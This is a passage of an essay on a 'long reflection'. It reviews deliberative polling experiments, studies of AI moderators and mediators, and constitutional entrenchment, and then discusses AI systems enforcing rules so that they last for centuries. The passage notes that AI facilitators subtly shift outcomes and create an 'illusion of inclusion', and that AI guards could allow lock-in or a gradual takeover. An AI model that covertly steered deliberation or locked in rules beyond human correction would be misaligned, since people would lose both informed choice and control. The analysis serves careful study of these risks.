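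Fishkin and his coauthors don't think participants' return to their old opinions defeats the purpose of a deliberative poll. Governments that consult the public want to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. Later, people forget, go back to their usual friends and news sources, and hear new arguments from one side.

Ord wants a long reflection to reach conclusions that people would still accept a thousand years later, and most of the conclusions people reached in Dallas did not last ten months. But the participants had gone home to a bitter election campaign, which is the kind of competition Christiano wants to keep away from deliberation. Perhaps people held better opinions in Dallas and ordinary politics then corrupted them, or perhaps the weekend swept people along and they recovered their judgement at home. The surveys can't show which happened, because they recorded what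 people thought and not whether they had good reasons for it.

### Like-minded groups in Finland

The Colorado and Dallas groups differed in so many ways that comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered. *Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2013) reports a 2012 Finnish experiment that varied only whether the groups discussing immigration were like-minded or mixed.

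The researchers first sent a survey to 12,000 adults around the city of Turku and scored the answers from 0 to 14, with higher scores meaning a friendlier attitude to immigration. They excluded people near the middle and invited 366 of the volunteers from the two sides, of whom 207 came. They formed ten groups of people who favoured immigration, five of people who wanted to restrict it, and eleven with four members from each side. Nearly all the groups had eight members. Every group had a moderator, who read out rules about respecting others and giving reasons, and every participant heard the same factual briefing. The sessions lasted four hours, including lunch.

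People who wanted less immigration became much more favourable to it in mixed groups, moving from an average of 4.33 to 6.12. In like-minded groups they also became more favourable, by 0.67 points, although the theory of group polarization predicted the opposite. People who favoured immigration didn't change significantly in mixed groups. In like-minded groups they became slightly more favourable, as the theory predicts, but this change was barely significant.

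The experiment is good evidence that a group's composition affects how its members' opinions change, because Grönlund and colleagues randomly assigned people to like-minded or mixed groups. It is much weaker evidence that moderators and rules prevent polarization, because every group had them. All the significant changes were toward more favourable views of immigration. The briefing may have unintentionally favoured immigration, or people may have been embarrassed to sound hostile in front of strangers. Some of the shift among restrictive participants could also be regression to the mean, since the researchers chose them for their low scores and people chosen this way tend to score closer to the average the next time. That would not explain why the shift was so much larger in the mixed groups.

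About half of the people invited wanted less immigration, and of these, 86 came and 97 stayed away. Those who stayed away opposed immigration more strongly than those who came, so the discussions lost some of the people whose views were furthest from the middle. The final survey took place three weeks after the event, compared with ten months in the American study.

To learn whether rules and moderators make a difference, researchers have to compare like-minded groups with and without them. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* describes another Finnish experiment, which tested whether norms of good deliberation reduce polarization in such groups. In *Samtal om svenskan*, a study of conversations about the Swedish language in Finland, Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) conclude that discussion rules combined with a moderator counteract polarization.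 Because the groups had both, the result doesn't show whether a group needs a trained moderator or would do as well with only a printed list of rules.

### Which features of the design matter

Deliberative polls combine random selection, balanced briefing, trained moderators and private final answers. These features work together, and researchers have tested only some of them separately.

| Feature | What it is meant to prevent | Evidence that it matters by itself |
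|---|---|---|
| Random selection of participants | Capture by activists and volunteers | Always part of the package in deliberative polls |
| Opponents in the same group | One-sided arguments | Varied at random in Finland, with a large effect on one side |
| Balanced briefing | One-sided arguments | Little change of opinion when people received information without discussion |
| Rules and a trained moderator | Domination, silence and disrespect | Varied together in like-minded groups, where they reduced polarization |
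| Private final answers | Pressure to conform | Not varied; anonymous opinions still became more extreme in Colorado |

The evidence about briefing comes from deliberative polls in which some people received the information but didn't join the discussion. Fishkin and colleagues report that these people changed their opinions little, if at all. This suggests that people need discussion to make use of a briefing. The result doesn't show whether the balance of the briefing matters, which researchers could test only by giving some groups a biased one.

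Apart from its effect on opinions, random selection may matter because it gives outsiders some reason to think they would have reached similar conclusions themselves. But inviting people at random doesn't produce a random sample if those with strong views stay at home, as many did in Turku.

Letting people answer freely can also conflict with reaching a decision. In *Fishkin and Luskin respond to Lupia, part 2*, Fishkin and his collaborator Robert Luskin say that much depends on whether a group is trying to reach consensus. A deliberative poll doesn't seek consensus, so that people can answer freely, but a long reflection would eventually need to turn many private opinions into a decision. A jury-like final stage might bring back the pressure to agree that earlier stages had avoided.

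More experiments would help, but Gastil (2018) argues in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation* that no realistic experiment can capture the full complexity of the theory. Testing every combination of just the five features in the table, each either present or absent, would require 32 kinds of group. With ten groups of each kind and 13 people in each group, that would take 4,160 participants, about eight times as many as came to Dallas.

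### AI moderators and mediators

AI systems could make such experiments cheaper by replacing human moderators. Stanford's online platform for deliberation already uses an automated moderator, which prompts shy participants, restrains abusive ones and moves the group on to the next subject. Fishkin and colleagues report that it has handled up to 1,000 people at once, in 104 small groups. A journalist who watched one session for the magazine *Democracy* found that one participant had thought the moderator's voice belonged to a member of Fishkin's staff.

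In an early and influential experiment, published in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested an AI mediator that collected the written opinions of a small group and drafted a statement for all of them to endorse. The members criticised the draft, and the system revised it. Participants generally preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards.

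A mediator that aims at endorsement could also produce false convergence. People who disagree about whether animals matter as much as humans could all endorse a statement that every being deserves appropriate respect. As with separate runs, organisers would have to ask about divisive cases to find out whether people really agree.

More recent trials have been less encouraging. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two studies in which 879 people, meeting by text in groups of three, decided how to divide a total of $7,200 in real donations between charities. One study compared three leading language models as facilitators, and the other compared several styles of facilitation with no facilitator. Facilitation did not significantly increase consensus, and it left people's shares of the conversation as unequal as before, but it measurably influenced the outcomes. Participants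 still consistently preferred to have a facilitator.

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) summarises recent trials and describes the same pattern, including an "illusion of inclusion" in which people feel more involved although participation is no more equal. This matters for any safeguard that relies on asking participants whether the process was fair. In America in One Room, more than 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. That is reassuring about obvious pressure, but people may not notice a moderator who lets one argument run slightly longer than another. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants were bad at noticing when their partner had told them something false.

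Talking to an AI also doesn't seem to be a full substitute for talking to opponents. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared earlier deliberative polls with conversations between individual people and six language models. In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points. In the AI conversations it grew by 0.03, which is too little to distinguish from no change. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. One possible reason is that a person alone with an AI may hear the other side's arguments but never hears them from someone who believes them, which Mill thought essential.

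An AI system that only adds arguments may be more useful than one that runs the discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot added missing arguments even when people knew it was an AI. Such a bot directly addresses the one-sided supply of arguments, but its builder decides which missing arguments it adds, and a group with no opponents present may not notice which ones it still leaves out.

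### What carries over to a long reflection

The most useful result for a long reflection is probably that a group's composition can change its conclusions. The same person may become more extreme among allies and more moderate among opponents, without being any more or less intelligent or sincere. The multiple-world experiments with songs and political opinions showed that early accidents can make similar groups diverge. The Colorado experiment showed that discussion doesn't necessarily correct this divergence, and that members of a group may agree more with each other as their views move further from everyone else's.

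This is a particular problem for schemes that use copies. A hundred copies of Nadia, all with her blind spots, would be the most like-minded group possible. They might feel less need to impress each other than strangers do, or they might compete to be the most faithful version of her. Nobody has run an experiment on copied or modified minds, so there is no way to tell. The Finnish results at least suggest including some of her opponents in the group.

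People's basic values may not respond to discussion as their policy opinions do. A voter can drop her support for a $15 minimum wage because she learns that living costs differ between regions, and still care about poor workers as much as before. *Deliberative Distortions* (2022) says that deliberation should move people's policy attitudes towards those they would hold with unlimited information and thought, given their own values and interests. On this account, the values stay fixed and serve as the standard. A long reflection would question the values themselves, so it would have no equally stable standard for measuring progress.

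The same work also lists ways discussion can change people's opinions without giving them better reasons. Members of a group may all drift towards one view, grow more extreme together, or be swayed by a few dominant members. Organisers could watch for these patterns without knowing the right answer to the moral question. For example, if opinions in nearly every group moved towards those of its richest or most talkative members, they would have reason to be suspicious.

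Moderation is a poor measure of whether people's views improved. Suppose a deliberative poll in 1850 had brought slave owners and abolitionists together, and both had moved towards a compromise that kept slavery but banned whipping. Polarization would have fallen, but the abolitionists would have moved further from the truth. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, question treating moderation as good and polarization as suspect. They looked again at the Finnish immigration experiment and found no difference in social background, thinking or emotional profile between people who became more extreme and those who became more moderate.

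Gains in knowledge are a better sign, but they don't settle moral questions either. In a Finnish experiment, people in like-minded groups learned about as much as people in mixed groups, judging by a quiz, but their opinions moved differently. Something in the discussion other than the facts on the quiz must have influenced opinions in at least one kind of group.

Whoever runs a discussion could also determine much of its result. Organisers can detect a biased moderator fairly easily if they assign people to groups at random. America in One Room had about 40 groups, and a group whose moderator pushed it in one direction would tend to differ from the rest. A biased briefing is harder to detect because it affects every group in the same way. In Dallas, opinion on all five of the polarized immigration proposals became more sympathetic to immigrants. Better arguments may explain this shift, but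 the same pattern would appear if the briefing materials slightly favoured that side.

One remedy would be to have rival teams each write a complete briefing, give each version to half the groups, and compare the results. If both halves reached the same conclusion, the choice of author probably mattered little, whereas a difference would show the organisers how much influence the author had. The test would still miss any assumption that both teams shared, and over a reflection lasting centuries, the teams would come from the same society as the people they were briefing.

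The largest difference between these experiments and a prolonged reflection is time. The longest discussion took a weekend, and the longest gap before researchers asked again about policy opinions was ten months. A small bias that wears off between meetings does little harm, but people in a long reflection would meet again before it had worn off, under the same rules and perhaps with the same moderators. The experiments don't show whether opponents who talked for decades would keep correcting each other or slowly become another like-minded group.

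## Fixing and amending the rules of the process

Nearly every safeguard depends on rules that outlast the people who wrote them. Nadia's panel can restore her from a checkpoint only if nobody abolishes the panel during her year as a fanatic. Isolated communities have to stay apart until the agreed date, even if one of them wants to convert the others. A ban on optimised persuasion achieves little if the first group to win a majority that way can repeal it. People who want these rules to last can entrench them, that is, make them harder to change than ordinary decisions.

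Entrenching a rule also protects any mistake in it. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) points out that the 1814 constitution was in some ways ahead of its time but barred Jews from Norway until an amendment in 1851 and Jesuits until 1956. The founders of a long reflection could make similar mistakes. They might give every human a vote and emulations none before anyone knows whether emulations are conscious. If the reflection goes well, the people who later live under these rules will also understand ethics better than the founders did.

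### Ways to make a rule hard to change

The simplest way to protect a rule is to require a supermajority to change it. An amendment to the United States Constitution normally needs two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In *Omnipotence and Immutability*, the philosopher Peter Suber imagines a country whose constitution permits slavery and guarantees religious freedom, and where voters need an 80 per cent majority to repeal either provision. He expects them to repeal the first and find the second almost impossible to remove. This is encouraging if most people already have the right view, but the same requirement would have preserved slavery in a country where a third of voters supported it.

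Delay gives people time to reconsider. In Norway, one parliament proposes an amendment, and a later parliament decides on it by a two-thirds vote after a general election. Suppose a bad amendment has a 30 per cent chance of winning any one vote and a good one has an 80 per cent chance. If each has to win three separate votes, the bad amendment's chance falls to about 3 per cent and the good one's to about 51 per cent. These figures assume that the votes are independent, and an election between votes makes them more independent than a week's pause does.

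Supporters of the bad amendment can also propose it repeatedly. After twenty attempts, they would have about a 42 per cent chance of passing it at least once, and one success is enough if the amendment includes rules that make it hard to repeal. Organisers could therefore require more votes for changes that make later changes harder than for changes that make them easier.

Some constitutions forbid amending certain principles. In March 1933 the German parliament, with its Communist members under arrest or in hiding, gave Hitler's government the power to make laws by itself. The vote met the Weimar constitution's two-thirds requirement for amendments. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that affects the country's division into states, the states' role in lawmaking, or the principles of human dignity and democracy. Garlicki and Roznai call this perhaps the most famous "eternity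 clause" in their editorial on such clauses, *Introduction* (2019), and see a growing tendency to limit what amendments may contain.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless people renew it. In Canada, a legislature that overrides certain constitutional rights has to renew the override every five years. The United States Constitution once combined a sunset with an unamendable clause. Until 1808, nobody could amend the provision that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves. Congress banned the trade as soon as that date arrived, but the founders had protected an atrocity for twenty years.

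Sunset clauses remove bad rules that nobody has the energy to repeal, but they also put good rules at risk. If a rule comes up for renewal every twenty years and has a 95 per cent chance of being renewed each time, it has a 77 per cent chance of surviving a century of renewals and an 8 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years of them.

Someone also has to decide whether an amendment is valid, and a court with that power can remove rules as well as protect them. India's Supreme Court ruled in 1973, by seven votes to six, that parliament may amend the constitution but not destroy its "basic structure", a term the constitution doesn't define. In 1976 parliament passed an amendment to stop courts from reviewing amendments, and the court struck it down in 1980. In Honduras, the constitution's ban on presidential re-election could not be amended, but the Supreme Court set it aside in 2015,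 and the sitting president then won a disputed second term.

### Amending in two steps

A clause can protect another rule without protecting itself. Under Article V of the United States Constitution, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. Suppose the other states want to reduce Wyoming to one senator, and Wyoming refuses. They could proceed in two steps:

1. They use the ordinary procedure to delete the sentence about consent. Wyoming still has two senators, so nobody has yet taken away its equal vote.
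2. They use the ordinary procedure again to remove one of Wyoming's senators. By now no rule requires Wyoming to agree.

Nobody has tried this. Suber notes that the wording doesn't settle whether it would work, because a court could decide that the sentence implicitly protects itself. Most German lawyers read their country's eternity clause, which also doesn't mention itself, this way. Portugal's 1976 constitution also listed provisions that no amendment could touch, but in 1989 parliament changed or removed some of them with little objection from politicians, scholars or judges.

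Drafters who require a special procedure for changing a rule can require the same procedure for repealing that requirement. In New South Wales, parliament needed a referendum both to abolish its upper house and to repeal the referendum requirement. When a later parliament tried to abolish the upper house by an ordinary act, the courts stopped it.

South Africa had a self-protecting clause too, which required a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together to change certain limits on racial discrimination. In 1952 the courts rejected an attempt to override these limits by simple majorities. The government then packed parliament with its supporters until it had a two-thirds majority.

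The same trick could be much easier in a long reflection that included emulations. If each emulation had a vote, a faction that couldn't win over two-thirds of the voters could copy one of its members a few billion times. An amendment rule for such a society would need to protect the definition of a voter as carefully as the size of the majority required.

Entrenchment can also fail because nobody enforces it. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* cites New Mexico, whose constitution allowed changes to one section only through a special convention. In 1970 the state's attorney general advised that an ordinary amendment could repeal this restriction. He had also advised that the legislature could propose amendments only in odd-numbered years, but it proposed eight in 1970 anyway. He doubted that a court would overturn these amendments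 if voters approved them.

### Whether a rule can change itself

A rule for changing rules may also be mistaken, and changing it raises a logical puzzle. Suppose an amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds of voters approve it. Two-thirds then approve a new rule, under which an amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters approve it. The new rule seems to get all its authority from the old one, but it contradicts the old one, because an amendment that wins 70 per cent of the vote is valid under the old rule and invalid under the new one. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that nobody can validly derive a conclusion that contradicts its premise, so an amendment rule can't authorise its own replacement.

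Ross accepted that the two rules avoid a conflict between laws if they are never in force at the same time, but he answered that the inference is still faulty because the argument for the new rule depends on the old one.

Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, agrees that using an amendment clause to amend itself involves a contradiction but denies that this makes the change unlawful. He found that 47 of the 50 American states had amended their own amendment clauses, and that lawyers didn't consider this controversial. In his view, a change is lawful if a society's officials and people accept it as lawful, whatever logicians think. He adds that if every valid law needed authority from an earlier, higher one, no legal system could have started.

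The alternative would be a top rule that nobody could lawfully change, which Suber thinks is worse than a contradiction. He argues that even a clause forbidding its own amendment can be amended if people accept the change. This is reassuring when the clause contains a mistake, but less so when the people have been manipulated. However carefully a safeguard is drafted, its permanence depends on later people being willing to obey it.

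### Binding later generations

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that one generation has no more right to bind the next than one country has to bind another. He calculated from European life tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead within nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that long. He didn't think the power to repeal laws was an adequate substitute, because factions, bribery and badly designed assemblies can stop a majority from repealing a law it dislikes, while a law with an expiry date lapses without anyone having to act.

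Madison replied that a government which ended on a fixed date might leave a period without government, and that frequent revision would encourage factions and weaken the respect that a constitution gains with age. He also argued that the living inherit improvements as well as obligations, and that people who don't repeal a law have tacitly agreed to it. The last argument is weak if repeal needs a supermajority, since a majority might oppose a law but be unable to repeal it.

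In a long reflection, people might live for thousands of years, in which case Jefferson's original majority would never die. But after five centuries, the people who voted for a rule may have changed at least as much as Parfit's nobleman.

The political theorist Jon Elster compared constitutions to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he largely withdrew the comparison. Ulysses bound himself, but people who write constitutions often mean to bind others, such as their political opponents and people not yet born. Ulysses also had sailors with wax in their ears to hold him to his decision, whereas a society has nobody outside it to hold it to its constitution. And people often write constitutions during a crisis, so the founders may be the ones carried away by passion.

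This suggests some caution about rules made just before a long reflection. The founders would probably have recently survived some great danger, and might entrench whatever seemed to have saved them. They could give every rule a short first term and make a permanent decision only after a few generations had lived under it. However, that would leave the rules weakest at the beginning, when old rivalries would still be fresh.

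### How long constitutions last

The best evidence on how long such rules last comes from national constitutions. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 new constitutional systems in independent states since 1789 and estimated their average life at 17 years. About 7 per cent don't last two years, and only 19 per cent last fifty. Their book *The Endurance of National Constitutions* reports that only half last more than nineteen years, the limit Jefferson proposed. Of more than 900 constitutions, only 14 have lasted a hundred years.

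Elkins and colleagues attribute many of these constitutional deaths to the choices of ambitious leaders. A president who wants to exceed his powers can obey the constitution, amend it or get rid of it. Brazil's constitution of 1934 would have barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Later presidents of Brazil and Argentina got amendments that let them run again, and their constitutions survived.

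Constitutions that are easy to amend therefore last longer. An easily amended constitution has an estimated 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for one that is hard to amend. Giving courts the power of constitutional review reduces the risk of replacement in any year by about 43 per cent. Ratification by referendum or an elected convention also helps constitutions last in democracies, but not in dictatorships. These are correlations, and trust among a country's politicians might make its constitution both easier to amend and longer-lasting.

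The United States has kept its constitution even though it is very hard to amend. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived to 122 although she smoked and reportedly ate two pounds of chocolate a week. They don't recommend copying either. Ginsburg and Melton prefer Norway as a model, since Norwegians have made 316 amendments to their constitution and turned a monarchy in which few people could vote into a parliamentary democracy.

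But a constitution can outlast many of the rules in it. The Brazilian and Argentine constitutions survived because their term limits were relaxed. Similarly, the founding document of a long reflection could remain in force for a thousand years but offer little protection if someone had removed its ban on manipulation in the third century.

A long reflection would also need its rules to last much longer than almost any constitution has. If half of constitutions end within nineteen years, their average risk of ending is about 3.6 per cent a year. The risk falls with age, and Elkins (2009), in *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, puts it at about 2 per cent a year by age fifty. The table shows how likely a rule is to survive if its yearly risk of being overturned is constant.

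| Yearly risk | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 2.6% | Practically never | Practically never |
| 2% | 13% | 1 in 600 million | Practically never |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A rule with a 1 per cent risk of ending each year would be safer than a typical fifty-year-old constitution, but it would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long, its yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 10,000. Better drafting alone seems very unlikely to reduce the risk that far.

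A shorter reflection could work with less durable rules. If fast artificial minds finished the reflection in ten years, rules with a 1 per cent risk of failing each year would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting until the end. But if those minds went through a thousand years of argument and politics in that decade, the rules might face as much pressure as they would over a thousand years.

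### Enforcement by AI systems

AI systems might be able to keep rules in force for the periods in the right-hand columns. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, lists some of the ways past governments lost control: foreign armies invaded, leaders aged and died, new technologies favoured new values, and soldiers joined coups. Loyal AI officials and soldiers would not age or change sides, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. The paper concludes that an institution with uncontested power could probably pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, assuming that people first learn to give AI systems the intended goals.

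Safeguards could protect a procedure instead of a particular set of values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. AI guards could stop a president from cancelling an election but would obey whoever won it. Rival groups could design the guards together and give them the power to enforce a compromise that no side trusted the others to keep. Elster thought a society had no equivalent of the sailors who kept Ulysses tied to the mast, and the guards would fill that role.

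Such guards would enforce a bad rule as faithfully as a good one. In March 1861, Congress tried to prevent the Civil War by approving a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it before the war made it moot. If enough states had ratified it, later Americans could still have ignored or repealed it, as Suber thinks people can do with any law, but AI guards ordered to apply the text would not have let them.

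AI enforcement would also remove one of the pressures that favour flexible rules. Elkins and his coauthors found that rigid constitutions tend not to last long, partly because people who can't amend them replace them. With AI enforcement, a rigid constitution could last as long as a flexible one, and people living under a bad rule could escape it only by means the founders had provided.

The founders would also have to anticipate cases that human officials now settle by judgement. New Mexico's attorney general, for example, was willing to let eight irregular amendments stand if the voters wanted them. An AI guard with that discretion could use common sense, but it could also allow a gradual takeover. Without it, the guard might void a good amendment because someone had proposed it in the wrong year.

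One way to limit these dangers is to entrench the rules gradually. Finnveden and colleagues describe how a society could first make its institutions stable enough to last a few decades, then a few centuries, as people became more confident about what they wanted. The same process could end in lock-in without any clear moment of decision, so they don't offer it mainly as a precaution. To protect against that, the founders could make the guards' authority expire unless people renewed it, so that doing nothing would return power to humans. The legal process that Bentham's Bulldog wants for taking back control from AIs would similarly give people a way to regain control.

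An attacker could also use any such exit. If a manipulator had even a 0.1 per cent chance each year of persuading people to dismiss the guards, the guards would probably be gone within a thousand years. But a society with no exit has to get its rules right on the first attempt. Unless the founders are nearly certain of their rules, they should probably accept some risk of takeover so that later people can correct the rules.

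### Whether a good regime would already know the answer

One forum critic doubts that anyone could write suitable rules before the reflection was nearly finished. To tell corruption from moral learning, the rule-writers would need to understand very well how people's values ought to develop, and they could then work out most of the answer directly.

The critic gives the example of someone who complains that she unfairly has less influence on the reflection just because she hates posting on Facebook. The regime could adjust the rules to compensate her. But if it made every such adjustment, it would steer people towards an answer it had already largely worked out, and the reflection would be like a performance of Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition with human actors. If it refused, people who love posting might gradually take over the future, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas.

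A defender of the long reflection in the same discussion accepts much of this. An AI could simulate the whole civilisation the way an author writes a story without planning its ending, letting the characters' choices decide what happens. It would soon have a fair idea of what the people in the civilisation would eventually conclude, and could use those conclusions to improve the process from the start. They would still be making the decisions, much as people can make real choices in a world governed by physical laws. But the critic can still ask why anyone should live through the reflection if a calculation could reach the same answer with less suffering and waste.

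A better reply is that recognising a corrupt process often takes much less knowledge than finding the right answer. A court can dismiss a juror for taking a bribe without knowing whether the defendant is guilty. Similarly, organisers can forbid threats, bribery, secret experiments on an audience and packing the electorate with copies, without knowing how much a mouse's pain matters. This reply doesn't help much with the Facebook complaint, because nobody has cheated, and it is unclear how much influence a person who dislikes public argument should have.

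The regime doesn't have to settle that question in advance if the participants can change the rules. They could argue about the complaint, try giving quieter people more influence for twenty years, and let the change expire if it worked badly. The critic's objection is much stronger against a regime that has to get every rule right at the start than against one that protects a few basic conditions and lets participants amend the rest. But it still applies to the choice of the first voters, because if people who love posting on Facebook dominate the first vote, they may see no reason to change the rule.
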